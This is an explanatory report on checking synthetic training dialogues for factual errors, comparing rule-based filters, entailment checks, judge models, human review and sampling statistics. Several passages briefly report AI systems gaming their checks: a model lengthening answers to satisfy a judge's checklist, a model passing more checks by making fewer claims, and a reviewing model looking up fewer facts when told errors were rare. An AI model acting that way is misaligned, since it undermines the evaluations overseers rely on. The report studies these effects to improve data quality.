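Longer or denser dialogues are more likely to contain an error. The dialogues in *ProKG-Dial* mention 48.6 key entities on average. If a dialogue made one claim for every two entities, it would make about 24 claims, and the same 1% error rate per claim would put at least one error in 21% of dialogues.

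The quality of the knowledge base can matter even more. A dialogue that uses three independent facts from a graph with a 15% error rate, as in the DBpedia sample, has a 39% chance of including a false one. With the 0.9% rate from the drug leaflets, the chance is under 3%.

Real claims are rarely independent. If software has merged two diseases, most of the claims in the resulting dialogue may be wrong together. This dependence concentrates the false claims in fewer dialogues without changing their expected number, which is 1,200 in 10,000 dialogues of 12 claims each.

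| How the errors occur | Dialogues with an error |
|---|---|
| Independently | 11.4% |
| Half from entries that are wrong throughout, half independently | 6.3% |
| Always all 12 together | 1% |

The share of affected dialogues can reach at most 12%, and only if every false claim is in a different dialogue. The calculation that assumes independent errors therefore gives close to the largest possible number of affected dialogues. Clustered errors could still be worse for the student, because 100 dialogues that are wrong from beginning to end may teach a false account of a disease more effectively than 1,200 isolated errors.

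Errors in different dialogues can also be related, because many dialogues may come from the same false entry. Checking several of those dialogues reveals little more than checking one. Marchesin and colleagues address a similar problem in knowledge graphs by sampling at most three facts about any one entity and adjusting the margin of error to account for the grouping. A developer checking dialogues should spread the sample over as many entries as possible.

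### Which standard each error breaks

The table below compares each dialogue with the entry the teacher received. If that entry already contained a mistake, the dialogue can be faithful to it and still be false.

| Source of error | Example | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| False or outdated entry | The dialogue names Humala as Peru's current president. | Factuality |
| Teacher corrects a false entry | The entry has 2013, and the dialogue has 1620. | Faithfulness |
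| Teacher replaces a correct entry | An old price replaces the new one. | Both |
| Wrong join in the knowledge base | A merged "MS" entry gives multiple sclerosis a heart-valve symptom. | Factuality |
| Wrong join by the teacher | The teacher attaches one disease's symptom to another. | Both |
| False premise | The assistant lists entry requirements for an imaginary degree. | Both |
| Qualifier, unit or negation lost before the rewrite | The entry gives an adult dose without the word "adult". | Factuality |
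| Qualifier, unit or negation lost in the rewrite | "15 mg per kilogram" becomes "15 mg". | Both |
| Unsupported addition that is true | The assistant adds that loratadine blocks histamine. | Faithfulness |
| Unsupported addition that is false | The assistant invents a minimum test score. | Both |
| Missing context | An American user gets the Australian age limit for alcohol. | Factuality |

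## What can automatic checks catch?

Developers usually check the dialogues with ordinary programs first, so that a language model, which takes more compute, has fewer left to check. The programs give the same result every time, while the model can interpret meaning but makes mistakes of its own.

The invented hay fever reply is a useful test case because it gives the adult dose of loratadine, 10 mg, for a four-year-old, and the entry contains no dose.

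### Format and duplicates

A format check parses the teacher's output in the format the prompt asked for, such as JSON, and confirms that the speakers alternate, no turn is empty and the number of turns is right. A duplicate check then compares the dialogues with each other and removes near copies. Neither verifies the facts, so the wrong dose passes both.

A format check can also distort the data if it silently drops whatever it can't read. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a project on explaining credit card recommendations in which the software skipped malformed claims and kept no copy of the original output, so Gupta can't tell how many claims it lost. In RefGPT's tests, long dialogues broke the template more often than short ones, so a developer who drops every failure may end up with mostly short dialogues. It helps to keep the rejected output and count it by length and topic.

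### Names and numbers

The next check needs a list of every name and number in the entry. A program flags any name or number in the assistant's turns that is not on the list. This takes almost no compute, and in the hay fever reply it would flag "10 mg", the one dangerous addition.

Gupta's system applies four rules of this kind. An optimisation program picks the best credit cards for a customer, and a language model explains the choice. For each claim, the model must list the evidence, names and numbers it used. Software then checks that the evidence exists, that the names and numbers are on the allowed lists, and that the evidence is of the right type for the claim. Across 150 recommendations, GPT-4o-mini broke the number rule 388 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

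Not all of those 388 were real errors. The rule compares numbers as text, so it rejects "2400.0" when the evidence has "2400.00". Converting both numbers to the same form would fix this. Rounding is harder to handle, because a tolerance that is harmless for a population figure may be dangerous for a dose. The four rules together rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Sonnet's, and Gupta warns against reading these figures as rates of false statements.

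False statements can also pass. The rules cover only the values that the model lists, so a number that appears in the explanation but not in the list goes unchecked. A developer can avoid this by having software search the text. But the allowed list combines the numbers from all the evidence, so a number applied to the wrong thing still passes. If the hay fever entry gave 5 mg for young children and 10 mg for adults, a reply recommending 10 mg for the four-year-old would pass. A reply that dropped the word "not" would also pass, because the rules check only names and numbers.

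Gupta also sent rejected claims back to the model with the reason for each rejection. The share of claims that passed rose from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Sonnet. But the number of passing claims per Sonnet explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67, so its pass rate improved because it made fewer claims. A second round of repairs made no clear difference.

### Claim by claim

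The false statement "Loratadine keeps pollen out of the nose" contains no number and no name that is missing from the entry. To catch it, the check has to deal with meaning, usually in three steps:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the assistant's replies and rewrites each one to make sense alone. "It should help" becomes "Loratadine should help with hay fever".
2. A model decides whether the entry supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
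3. Software rejects the dialogue if any claim lacks support, or returns it to the teacher with that claim marked.

Step 2 tests entailment, or whether one text follows from another. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) explains that early entailment models could read only short passages, so developers had to cut long documents down. Most database entries are short enough that this limit doesn't matter.

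Step 1 is a weak point, because claims that the model fails to list go unchecked. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) had six models split the same articles into claims. GPT-4o found 22 per article on average, and the other five found 14 to 16. Changing the model that lists the claims may therefore change the pass rate even when the dialogues stay the same.

The three steps also miss omissions. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) compares generated text with a complete structured record, so it can measure both precision, the share of claims that the record supports, and coverage, the share of the record that the text includes. An assistant that says only "Loratadine is a medicine for hay fever" has perfect precision but low coverage. Scoring precision alone rewarded models for saying less, and adding coverage changed which models scored best.

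A short reply like that may be fine for training, but leaving out a condition is a problem. To find missing conditions, the developer can reverse the test by listing the statements in the entry and looking for each in the dialogue. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* uses this direction to check whether summaries include the claims from an article. A dialogue doesn't need to cover its whole entry, so the reversed test should require only the conditions attached to facts the assistant uses.

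Before relying on a checker, a developer can test it with planted errors. Elaraby and Maheswari had GPT-4o write true claims about a document and then introduce errors by adding a negation, swapping a name, reversing a relation or inserting a plausible detail that the document lacked. Human reviewers agreed with the intended label for 97% to 99% of a sample of 540. The share of planted errors that the checker finds gives a rough catch rate. This rate may be too high, because planted errors may differ from those a teacher model makes by accident.

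### Turning the dialogue back into triples

If the entries are triples, a model can extract triples from the finished dialogue, and software can compare them with the originals. The model might extract (loratadine, treats, hay fever), (pollen, causes, hay fever) and (loratadine, daily dose, 10 mg) from the hay fever reply. The software would match the first two to the entry and flag the dose, which is not in the entry. It would also list any facts in the entry that the dialogue left out.

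The comparison is difficult because the software has to recognise the same fact when it is written differently. For example, the entry may store the medicine as (hay fever, medicine, loratadine). Triples also drop conditions, so an adult dose can look the same as a general dose.

Extraction is less reliable than rewriting. Faez, Tahaei and colleagues (2025) argue in *InvertiTune* that current models are better at turning a graph into text than at recovering a graph from text. They also warn that extraction can miss relations spread across a passage. Such relations are common in dialogue, where the user may name a disease and the assistant may name a medicine for "it" three turns later.

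Training a model to check the triples can bring back the same errors. Faez and colleagues describe an earlier method, GraphJudge, in which one model drafts triples and another learns from those drafts which triples to accept. If the drafts are wrong, the second model may learn to accept similar mistakes. A triple that doesn't match is therefore a good reason to look at the dialogue, but it doesn't prove there is an error.

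### Hiding a fact

The previous two checks depend on a model's judgment of whether two statements mean the same thing. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, mostly avoid that by asking questions whose answer is a single name:

1. Software takes two linked facts from a knowledge graph, which involve three entities.
2. It hides one of the entities at random.
3. A language model writes a passage from the facts, with a gap where the hidden name belongs.
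4. The model being trained fills the gap, and a simple program compares its answer with the hidden name.

In one example, the passage describes an inherited nerve disease, the location of the responsible gene, and the function of its protein. The answer is the gene's name, TRPV4.

Exact matching can reject correct answers. Suppose the passage says that pollen causes hay fever and that one medicine for it is "{ }". The program accepts "loratadine" but rejects "cetirizine", another common hay fever medicine. The program also checks only the gap, so the answer would still match if the model that wrote the passage had added a false detail elsewhere.

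The accuracy of the answers depends on the graph, which a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, extracted from text. Two PhD students compared 200 entities and 200 relations with their source passages and found that 97% of the entities and 95.5% of the relations matched. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own extraction on 1,000 passages, it rated 73% of entities and 81% of relations correct. The two tests used different samples and criteria, so comparing them doesn't show which result is more accurate. Both checked the graph against its source text, so neither could detect mistakes in that text.

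Yuan and colleagues designed these questions for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached 78.5% on a Chinese medical exam. When the researchers used the same question-answer pairs for SFT, the model scored 54.1%, below the 73.0% of its standard chat version. The researchers suspect that such short, uniform answers are unsuitable for SFT.

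The questions could still help check dialogues written in another way. A developer could hide "loratadine", show a second model the finished dialogue and see whether it can fill the gap. A correct answer would suggest that the fact survived the rewrite, though if the fact is well known, the second model might answer correctly without using the dialogue. The test also would not check the added dose.

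### How reliable are judge models?

A judge model can look for all these errors at once. The developer gives it the entry, the dialogue and a list of error types, and asks it to quote each faulty passage, name the type of error and explain the problem. Software then rejects any dialogue with a serious error.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in this role. In one task, the models looked for errors in short texts based on structured data, such as weather forecasts and football results. In another, they looked for propaganda techniques in news articles. The researchers reviewed 216 of the passages the models had marked and judged 49.5% of the markings fully correct and another 9.2% partly correct. For reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, 56.4% were fully correct. For human annotators on the data task, the figure was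 45.3%.

Some of the remaining markings identified a real problem but gave it the wrong label, which matters little if the developer only wants to reject bad dialogues. Others were false alarms. The models marked rounded values as misleading, and one wrongly reported that wind speed measurements were missing. The review covered only passages that the models had marked, so the 49.5% doesn't show how many errors they missed. Marking passages is also a poor way to find omissions, since there are no words to mark.

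Kasner and colleagues tested two models with and without detailed instructions, and both did better with them. Checking 1,000 texts cost about $3.60 with o3-mini and $500 with crowdworkers, which explains why developers put up with mistakes in automatic checks.

Judges do better when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *Synthetic Clarification and Correction Dialogues about Data-Centric Tasks*, Poelitz and McKenna (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to check synthetic conversations about tables against known answers. They compared the verdicts of five possible judges with those of human reviewers. The correlation ranged from 0.56 for small models to 0.89 for the best large one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about formatting, such as whether 0.59 matched a reference answer of 0.6.

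More recent judges can be much more accurate, depending on the task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. The models were 91% to 93% accurate on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test of such judgments, but averaged 71% on 300 pairs about safety. Choosing between two responses is a different task from finding an unsupported claim, so these figures can't replace the 49.5%.

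Irrelevant features can also sway a judge. Gupta had GPT-4o compare pairs of explanations without showing it the evidence. It chose the first explanation in 83% of cases, and it preferred explanations written without the detailed evidence to those that had passed the four rules. Yuan and colleagues rewarded a model only for satisfying a judge's checklist. Longer answers satisfied more items, so the model's answers grew until the computers ran out of memory. Having the teacher rewrite each dialogue until a judge approves it also favors whatever satisfies the judge, though less strongly.

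### Letting the checker rewrite the answer

Some pipelines both detect and correct faulty answers. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model being improved writes new questions, and software selects 500 of them each round. GPT-5-mini then receives each question with a candidate answer and a warning not to trust that answer blindly. It returns a verdict, a short reason and the answer to use for training. If the candidate is correct, GPT-5-mini only tidies the wording; otherwise, it writes a new answer.

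After five rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 72.9% on four tests, mostly of maths and science, compared with 71.9% when trained on human data alone. With two simpler ways of writing the questions, it averaged 71.2% and 71.5%, even though GPT-5-mini checked those answers too. Correct answers to unhelpful questions apparently didn't improve the model much. Since every synthetic method used the same checker, the comparison can't show how much the checking contributed.

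This design is risky for a knowledge base because GPT-5-mini has no source to consult and may replace the entry's facts with its own. It effectively acts as a second teacher, since its additions go straight into the training data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that its errors and biases can spread. It would be safer to give the checker the entry, let it delete claims but not add them, and rerun the name and number check on the result.

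### Why a judge may share the teacher's blind spots

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.

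When two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer, even if they came from different companies. Models from the same company also agreed more often, but after allowing for accuracy the difference was only about two percentage points, or seven in a larger set of models. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

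They then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. A teacher and judge that both learned 10 mg as the normal dose of loratadine could likewise miss the error in the hay fever reply.

Giving the judge the entry reduces this risk, because the judge can then reject the dose as unsupported without knowing the right one. Some risk remains because two models may misread a passage in the same way, for example by treating a planned school transfer as one that happened.

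Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues measured how strongly judges' errors were correlated, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 that they always err together. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The researchers' main group was ten judges built from five small open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. For GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy on the general pairs from 92% to 93%, and lowered it on the safety pairs from 71% to 68%.

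Small open models shared few errors with the leading ones. Adding five of them to a group of six leading models doubled the independent information, but a majority vote of all 11 was slightly less accurate on the general pairs than a vote of the best three. A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a separate type of grading system.

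A related problem is that a judge grading finished students may favour the one trained on its own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained students on answers from three teacher models, then had those models judge the students in pairs. The score below shows how much the judges favoured their own students. If a student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other, the average is 50%, and the student's score is 20% because 60% is one-fifth higher than 50%. The table averages the scores over both students in a pair and two sets of test questions.

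| Models acting as teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are fair, because the measure compares the two judges with each other and would also be zero if they shared the same bias. Li and colleagues found that the problem was worst for subjective questions, which suggests that a strict comparison with an entry would suffer less. They also studied the grading of students, not the filtering of training data. Still, a developer who uses one model as teacher, filter and final judge has no independent check.

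### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 dialogues are bad. A check catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dialogues | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Bad dialogues | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 8,650 | 1,350 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,650 dialogues that pass, 100 (about 1.2%) are bad. Only 400 of the 1,350 flags (about 30%) are right. Most flags are wrong because good dialogues far outnumber bad ones. If 20% of the dialogues were bad, the same check would be right about 67% of its flags. Developers therefore can't use a published figure such as Kasner and colleagues' 49.5% to predict how many of the flags on their own data will be right.

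The 1.2% also doesn't show how the remaining errors are distributed. Suppose the 500 bad dialogues concern 50 facts, with ten wrong dialogues and ten right ones for each fact. If the check misses errors at random, it leaves about two wrong dialogues and nine right ones for each fact. But its misses may be systematic, so that it catches every error about 40 of the facts and none about the other ten.

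| Misses | Facts affected | Wrong dialogues left per fact | Right dialogues left per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 2 | 9 |
| Systematic, errors the check recognises | 40 | 0 | 9 |
| Systematic, errors it never recognises | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The check still leaves 100 bad dialogues in total, but for ten facts the student is now trained on the false version more often than the true one.

Systematic misses also make a second check less useful. If a second check has the same error rates but errs independently, it catches 80 of the remaining 100 bad dialogues, and the share of bad ones falls from 1.2% to about 0.3%. A second check that misses the same bad dialogues as the first catches none of the 100, and if it still rejects another 10% of the good dialogues, the share of bad ones rises slightly, to 1.3%.

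### Errors in the entry

Checking a dialogue against its entry cannot reveal an error in the entry. If the entry gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and the assistant repeats it, the name is on the list, the entry supports the claim and the extracted triple matches. The gap-filling test accepts "Sydney" and marks "Canberra" wrong. A judge that uses only the entry, as instructed, will also approve the dialogue. Improving these checks would only make them accept the mistake more consistently.

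A judge that answers from its own knowledge would probably catch this error, but it would be much less reliable on obscure facts and recent changes.

A developer should therefore keep this check separate from the filter and use it to list entries to investigate. Comparing the entries with a second database can add to the list, as long as neither database contains data copied from the other.

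## What can manual correction catch, and what does it miss?

Reviewers usually accept, edit or reject a finished dialogue. In *Delulu* (2026), a collection of correct and faulty computer code, experts review only the samples that have passed automatic checks. They reject samples with fundamental flaws and edit those with small problems, and software then checks every edited sample again. All 207 edits passed, but this second check is still worth copying because an editor can easily type "50 mg" instead of "5 mg".

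For *TalkFa*, Jamshidi, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) reviewed 4,184 dialogues that GPT-4o had written from paragraphs of the Farsi Wikipedia. Each dialogue has six turns, and every turn comes with a quotation or summary of the part of the paragraph it is based on. One native speaker corrected the language and compared these quotations and summaries with the paragraph. A second then checked each dialogue for fluency, consistency and faithfulness.

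Together they changed 2,661 dialogues, nearly two-thirds. Besides fixing errors, they rewrote lines to sound more natural or to suit Iranian culture, so the share they changed isn't an error rate. The two rates can differ widely. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), native speakers edited 60.3% of the Nepali translations they reviewed but judged 95.9% valid.

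Another Farsi speaker later rated 100 of the Wikipedia dialogues for factual grounding and gave them an average of 2.8 out of 3, so some additions probably remained after the manual correction. In a sample dialogue about painted eggs, one speaker remembers dyeing them with pomegranate skins as a child, but the printed part of the source paragraph doesn't mention pomegranates.

### With and without the entry

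The errors a reviewer can catch depend on what they know and whether they can see the entry. In the hay fever dialogue, for example, the assistant recommends the adult dose of loratadine for a four-year-old. In the first version below, the teacher added the dose. In the second, the entry wrongly gave 10 mg as the dose for young children, and the teacher copied it.

| Reviewer | Dose added by the teacher | Dose copied from a wrong entry |
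|---|---|---|
| Layperson without the entry | Probably accepts it | Probably accepts it |
| Layperson with the entry | Can see that the entry has no dose | Probably accepts it |
| Pharmacist without the entry | Can see that the dose is wrong | Can see that the dose is wrong |
| Pharmacist with the entry | Can see both problems | Can trace the mistake to the entry |

Laypeople may struggle to find errors even with the source in front of them. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, hired 124 people online to find errors in short promotional texts that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. To see who was paying attention, they included some obvious errors, such as a hotel in Dubai with views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed this check. Experts then looked at 60 of the passages that workers had marked as errors and found nothing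 wrong in 32 of them.

False alarms were worse with long descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that when workers couldn't find a fact quickly, they marked it as an error. Many database entries are much shorter than a hotel description, so laypeople might do better with those.

### What reviewers catch

Most people can spot an assistant that contradicts itself, answers the wrong question or sounds cheerful about a serious diagnosis. Native speakers also notice stilted lines. In another part of *TalkFa*, a set of translated everyday conversations, most edits improved fluency, phrasing or cultural fit.

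Experts can catch dangerous errors of detail in their own field. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often correct names, doses and test details in AI-drafted notes. *For the record*, a review of research on such notes, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Experience seems to help reviewers catch invented details. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers checked 50 notes drafted by a language model and found one such detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. These doctors could compare the draft with a real case, whereas someone checking a training dialogue has only the entry and their own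 knowledge.

Some errors are much easier to see than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and people had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

| Error in the figure | Share of cases caught |
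|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| A figure that breaks the rules for the task | 31% |

The rules were on every screen, but applying them took some understanding of the subject. A comparable error in a dialogue might be a dose that ignores a condition in the entry. People also rejected correct figures. For one table, where the answer depended on a technical distinction, only 21% accepted the correct figure. A reviewer who didn't understand that distinction could change a true statement into a false one.

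### How many errors get through

In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took 500 short news summaries that people had labelled consistent with their source articles. They had a language model suggest as many possible errors as it could, then decided for themselves which were real. They found inconsistencies in 128 of the 500, or 26%. They set aside another 88 because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real, which left 284 they still considered consistent.

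Checking a summary against a news article is quite close to checking a dialogue against its entry. But a news article is longer than most entries, and the researchers applied a strict standard. If a summary gave a footballer's first name and the article didn't, they counted it as an error even if the name was correct. A true addition like that would often be harmless in a training dialogue.

Manual annotations can still contain errors after a second person checks them. For *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), experts read 100 machine-learning papers and recorded how each dataset was made, including whether people or models had labelled the data. A second expert then checked these records for mistakes. When the researchers reviewed 100 of the annotations with the help of GPT-4.1 mini, 26% were still wrong.

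That task is much less like checking dialogues. The experts had to find small details in long papers, and many of their mistakes came from confusing human labels with machine labels. Their 26% is good reason to doubt that a second review removes every error, but a poor estimate of how many bad dialogues would remain.

Errors can also remain when a second review changes very little. *TalkFa* includes 2,070 dialogues adapted from plays. The first round of review changed 19.1% of them and the second changed 1.4%, which Jamshidi and colleagues interpret as a sign that quality had stabilised. But the same two reviewers did both rounds, so they may have missed the same errors twice.

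### How a draft influences its editor

An editor sees the draft's answer before working out their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
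|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped somewhat, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. In a training dialogue, the reply acts as the suggestion. A reviewer who reads "the usual dose is 10 mg once a day" has a plausible number in mind before thinking about the child's age.

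Reviewing a draft can also make people more confident without making them faster. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions tended to adopt them and felt surer of their work. People took 66 to 79 seconds per quotation with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 without, although part of the difference may be because those with suggestions also answered a question about how helpful they were.

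When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade the language models, the models' scores rose. Human-approved dialogues could similarly inflate scores if a developer used them as a test set, because reviewers may have approved some of the teacher's mistakes. However, the themes were a matter of interpretation, and people may be less easily swayed when a question has a definite answer.

Beck and colleagues found that the effort of making a correction also affects how many errors people catch. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one let more wrong figures through than those who only had to reject them. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

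In a medical dataset, a missed error can be much worse than a false alarm, so it may be better to let reviewers flag a problem and leave the correction to someone else. The developer can also delay showing reviewers the draft reply. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a text-labelling project, people saw a model's answer only after giving their own. A reviewer of dialogues could similarly read the user's question and the source entry, note what a good reply should contain, and then read the assistant's version. This would be slow, so it would suit a small sample better than a whole dataset.

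Reviewers may also check less carefully if they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one Claude model checked another's drafts, 30% of which contained errors. When the researchers told the reviewer that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer facts per draft. According to the paper, this is not direct evidence about people. Still, a developer loses nothing by not telling reviewers that the dialogues are nearly perfect.

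There is less evidence on fatigue. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. They may have been getting tired or getting used to the task. Everyone also saw the same three tables first, so those may have taken longer for other reasons. Each session covered only ten tables, which is too few to measure how carefully someone reads after hundreds of dialogues in a week.

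### When experts disagree

If two experts disagree about a dialogue, at least one of them may be wrong, or the question may not have a clear answer. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa (κ), which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had two people check the same 150 summaries, and the two reviewers agreed on 88% of them. Their κ was 0.73, which implies that they would have agreed on about 56% by chance.

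Agreement is often lower when the question is broader. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026), ten researchers and students chose the better of two replies from a maths tutor, and their agreement had a κ of 0.55. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) reports a κ of only 0.31 for clinicians who judged which of two medical answers was safer.

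That last figure may understate how well doctors can catch unsafe advice, because two reasonable answers may differ only slightly in safety. Clinicians would probably agree much more about a double dose for a child. It should help to ask reviewers about specific claims, such as whether a dose is right for the user's age, instead of whether a dialogue is safe overall.

### What a model can add

Models can find errors that people overlook. Using a model's suggestions, Peisakhovsky and colleagues increased the number of known errors in their full set of summaries by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. In *WhoSaidIt*, human annotators missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was evidence that the speaker was vegetarian, but a model identified it.

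More recent models can do well on longer texts. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where text had been deleted from the paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it's unclear how much work a person would need to do to separate them from the real errors.

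Ordinary software can also help reviewers find errors. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests translations of mathematical statements into formal language. Experts reviewed the statements its checks flagged and found real defects in several that existing datasets labelled correct. A language model had missed many of the defects that a numerical check found.

But the models that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested missed some errors, most often details that were true but absent from the source, such as the name of the asteroid Ryugu in a summary of an article that mentioned only "an asteroid". When people replaced these details with false ones, a model caught 88.1% of the replacements. It seems to have accepted the originals because they matched facts it had learned in training. In *MeditronFO*, two judge models found only three of six factual errors and one of four inventions, though these numbers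 are too small to give a reliable rate.

A person and a model can each catch some errors the other misses. A reviewer who starts with the model's list may check only what is on it, so it's probably better for the person to review the dialogue first, then look at the model's suggestions and decide which are right.

### What a random sample can show

In one simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note. At that speed, 50,000 dialogues would take one person 3,750 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Most developers of large datasets therefore check a random sample.

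Suppose a reviewer reads 200 random dialogues and finds no errors. If a share $p$ of all the dialogues is bad, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{200}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.015$$

The sample is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or 750 bad dialogues in 50,000, assuming the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer misses a quarter of them, the limit rises to about 2%, or 1,000 bad dialogues.

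Results from published samples often look more reassuring than they should. In *FormalRx* (2026), a project on errors in formal mathematics, people checked 200 synthetic examples and found 196 correctly labelled. The error rate in the sample is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 4.5%. *FinToolSyn* (2026) reports that finance specialists accepted 94.2% of a random sample and treats this as confirmation that its method is reliable. If the 5.8% rejection rate holds across the dataset's 148,000 examples, about 8,600 are unacceptable.

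A sample is even less useful for finding a rare systematic error. Suppose one bad entry lies behind 20 of the 50,000 dialogues. The chance that a sample of 200 includes at least one of them is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{20}{50{,}000}\right)^{200}\approx 0.08$$

For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read nearly 7,000 dialogues. But if every entry produced 20 dialogues, there are only 2,500 entries, and an expert could check all of them against an outside source in about 208 hours, at five minutes each. This check would catch false entries, but not mistakes the teacher made while rewriting them.

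An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, native speakers reviewed translations that an automatic system had accepted and judged 73.1% of them valid. The figure was 95.9% for Nepali but 46.6% for Tamil. A developer with a medical knowledge base should therefore sample each field of medicine separately, and take extra samples where an error would do the most harm.

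### Fixing the dialogue or fixing its source

Correcting only the dialogues in a sample barely changes the dataset. If 1,000 of 50,000 dialogues are bad, a sample of 200 will contain about four, and fixing those leaves about 996. The sample is far more useful if the developer uses it to find what caused the errors.

*X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 150 synthetic programming tasks, which found that 12.7% had wrong expected test results. In 94% of these errors, the expected result was blank because the task didn't specify its input and output format. The researchers added a simple filter that rejects such cases throughout the dataset. Correcting only the 150 tasks by hand would have left the same fault in the rest of the dataset.

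Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues made similar changes after a clinician rejected 10 of 60 items (16.7%) from an early version of their medical training data. They regenerated answers that had been cut off, and dropped questions with a known answer if the teacher failed to reach it in eight attempts. With only 60 items, the true rejection rate could have been between about 9% and 28%, but even this rough check revealed these faults.

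Four clinicians also rewrote the prompts before the final data was generated. One prompt told the model to avoid outdated treatments. The clinicians narrowed this instruction because an older treatment may be the best one available in places with few resources. They also removed wording that assumed the patient was in the United States. A reviewer who read one dialogue at a time might never have noticed either problem, since each reply could look sensible.

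Researchers sometimes find errors by checking the trained student model's replies. Petukhova and colleagues noticed that their maths tutoring model often copied a wrong number from the problem or the pupil's answer. They automatically created 20,000 new training pairs, each with a good reply and a version of it with altered numbers, and trained the model to prefer the good one. The share of replies that GPT-5 judged factual rose from 60.1% to 70.1%.

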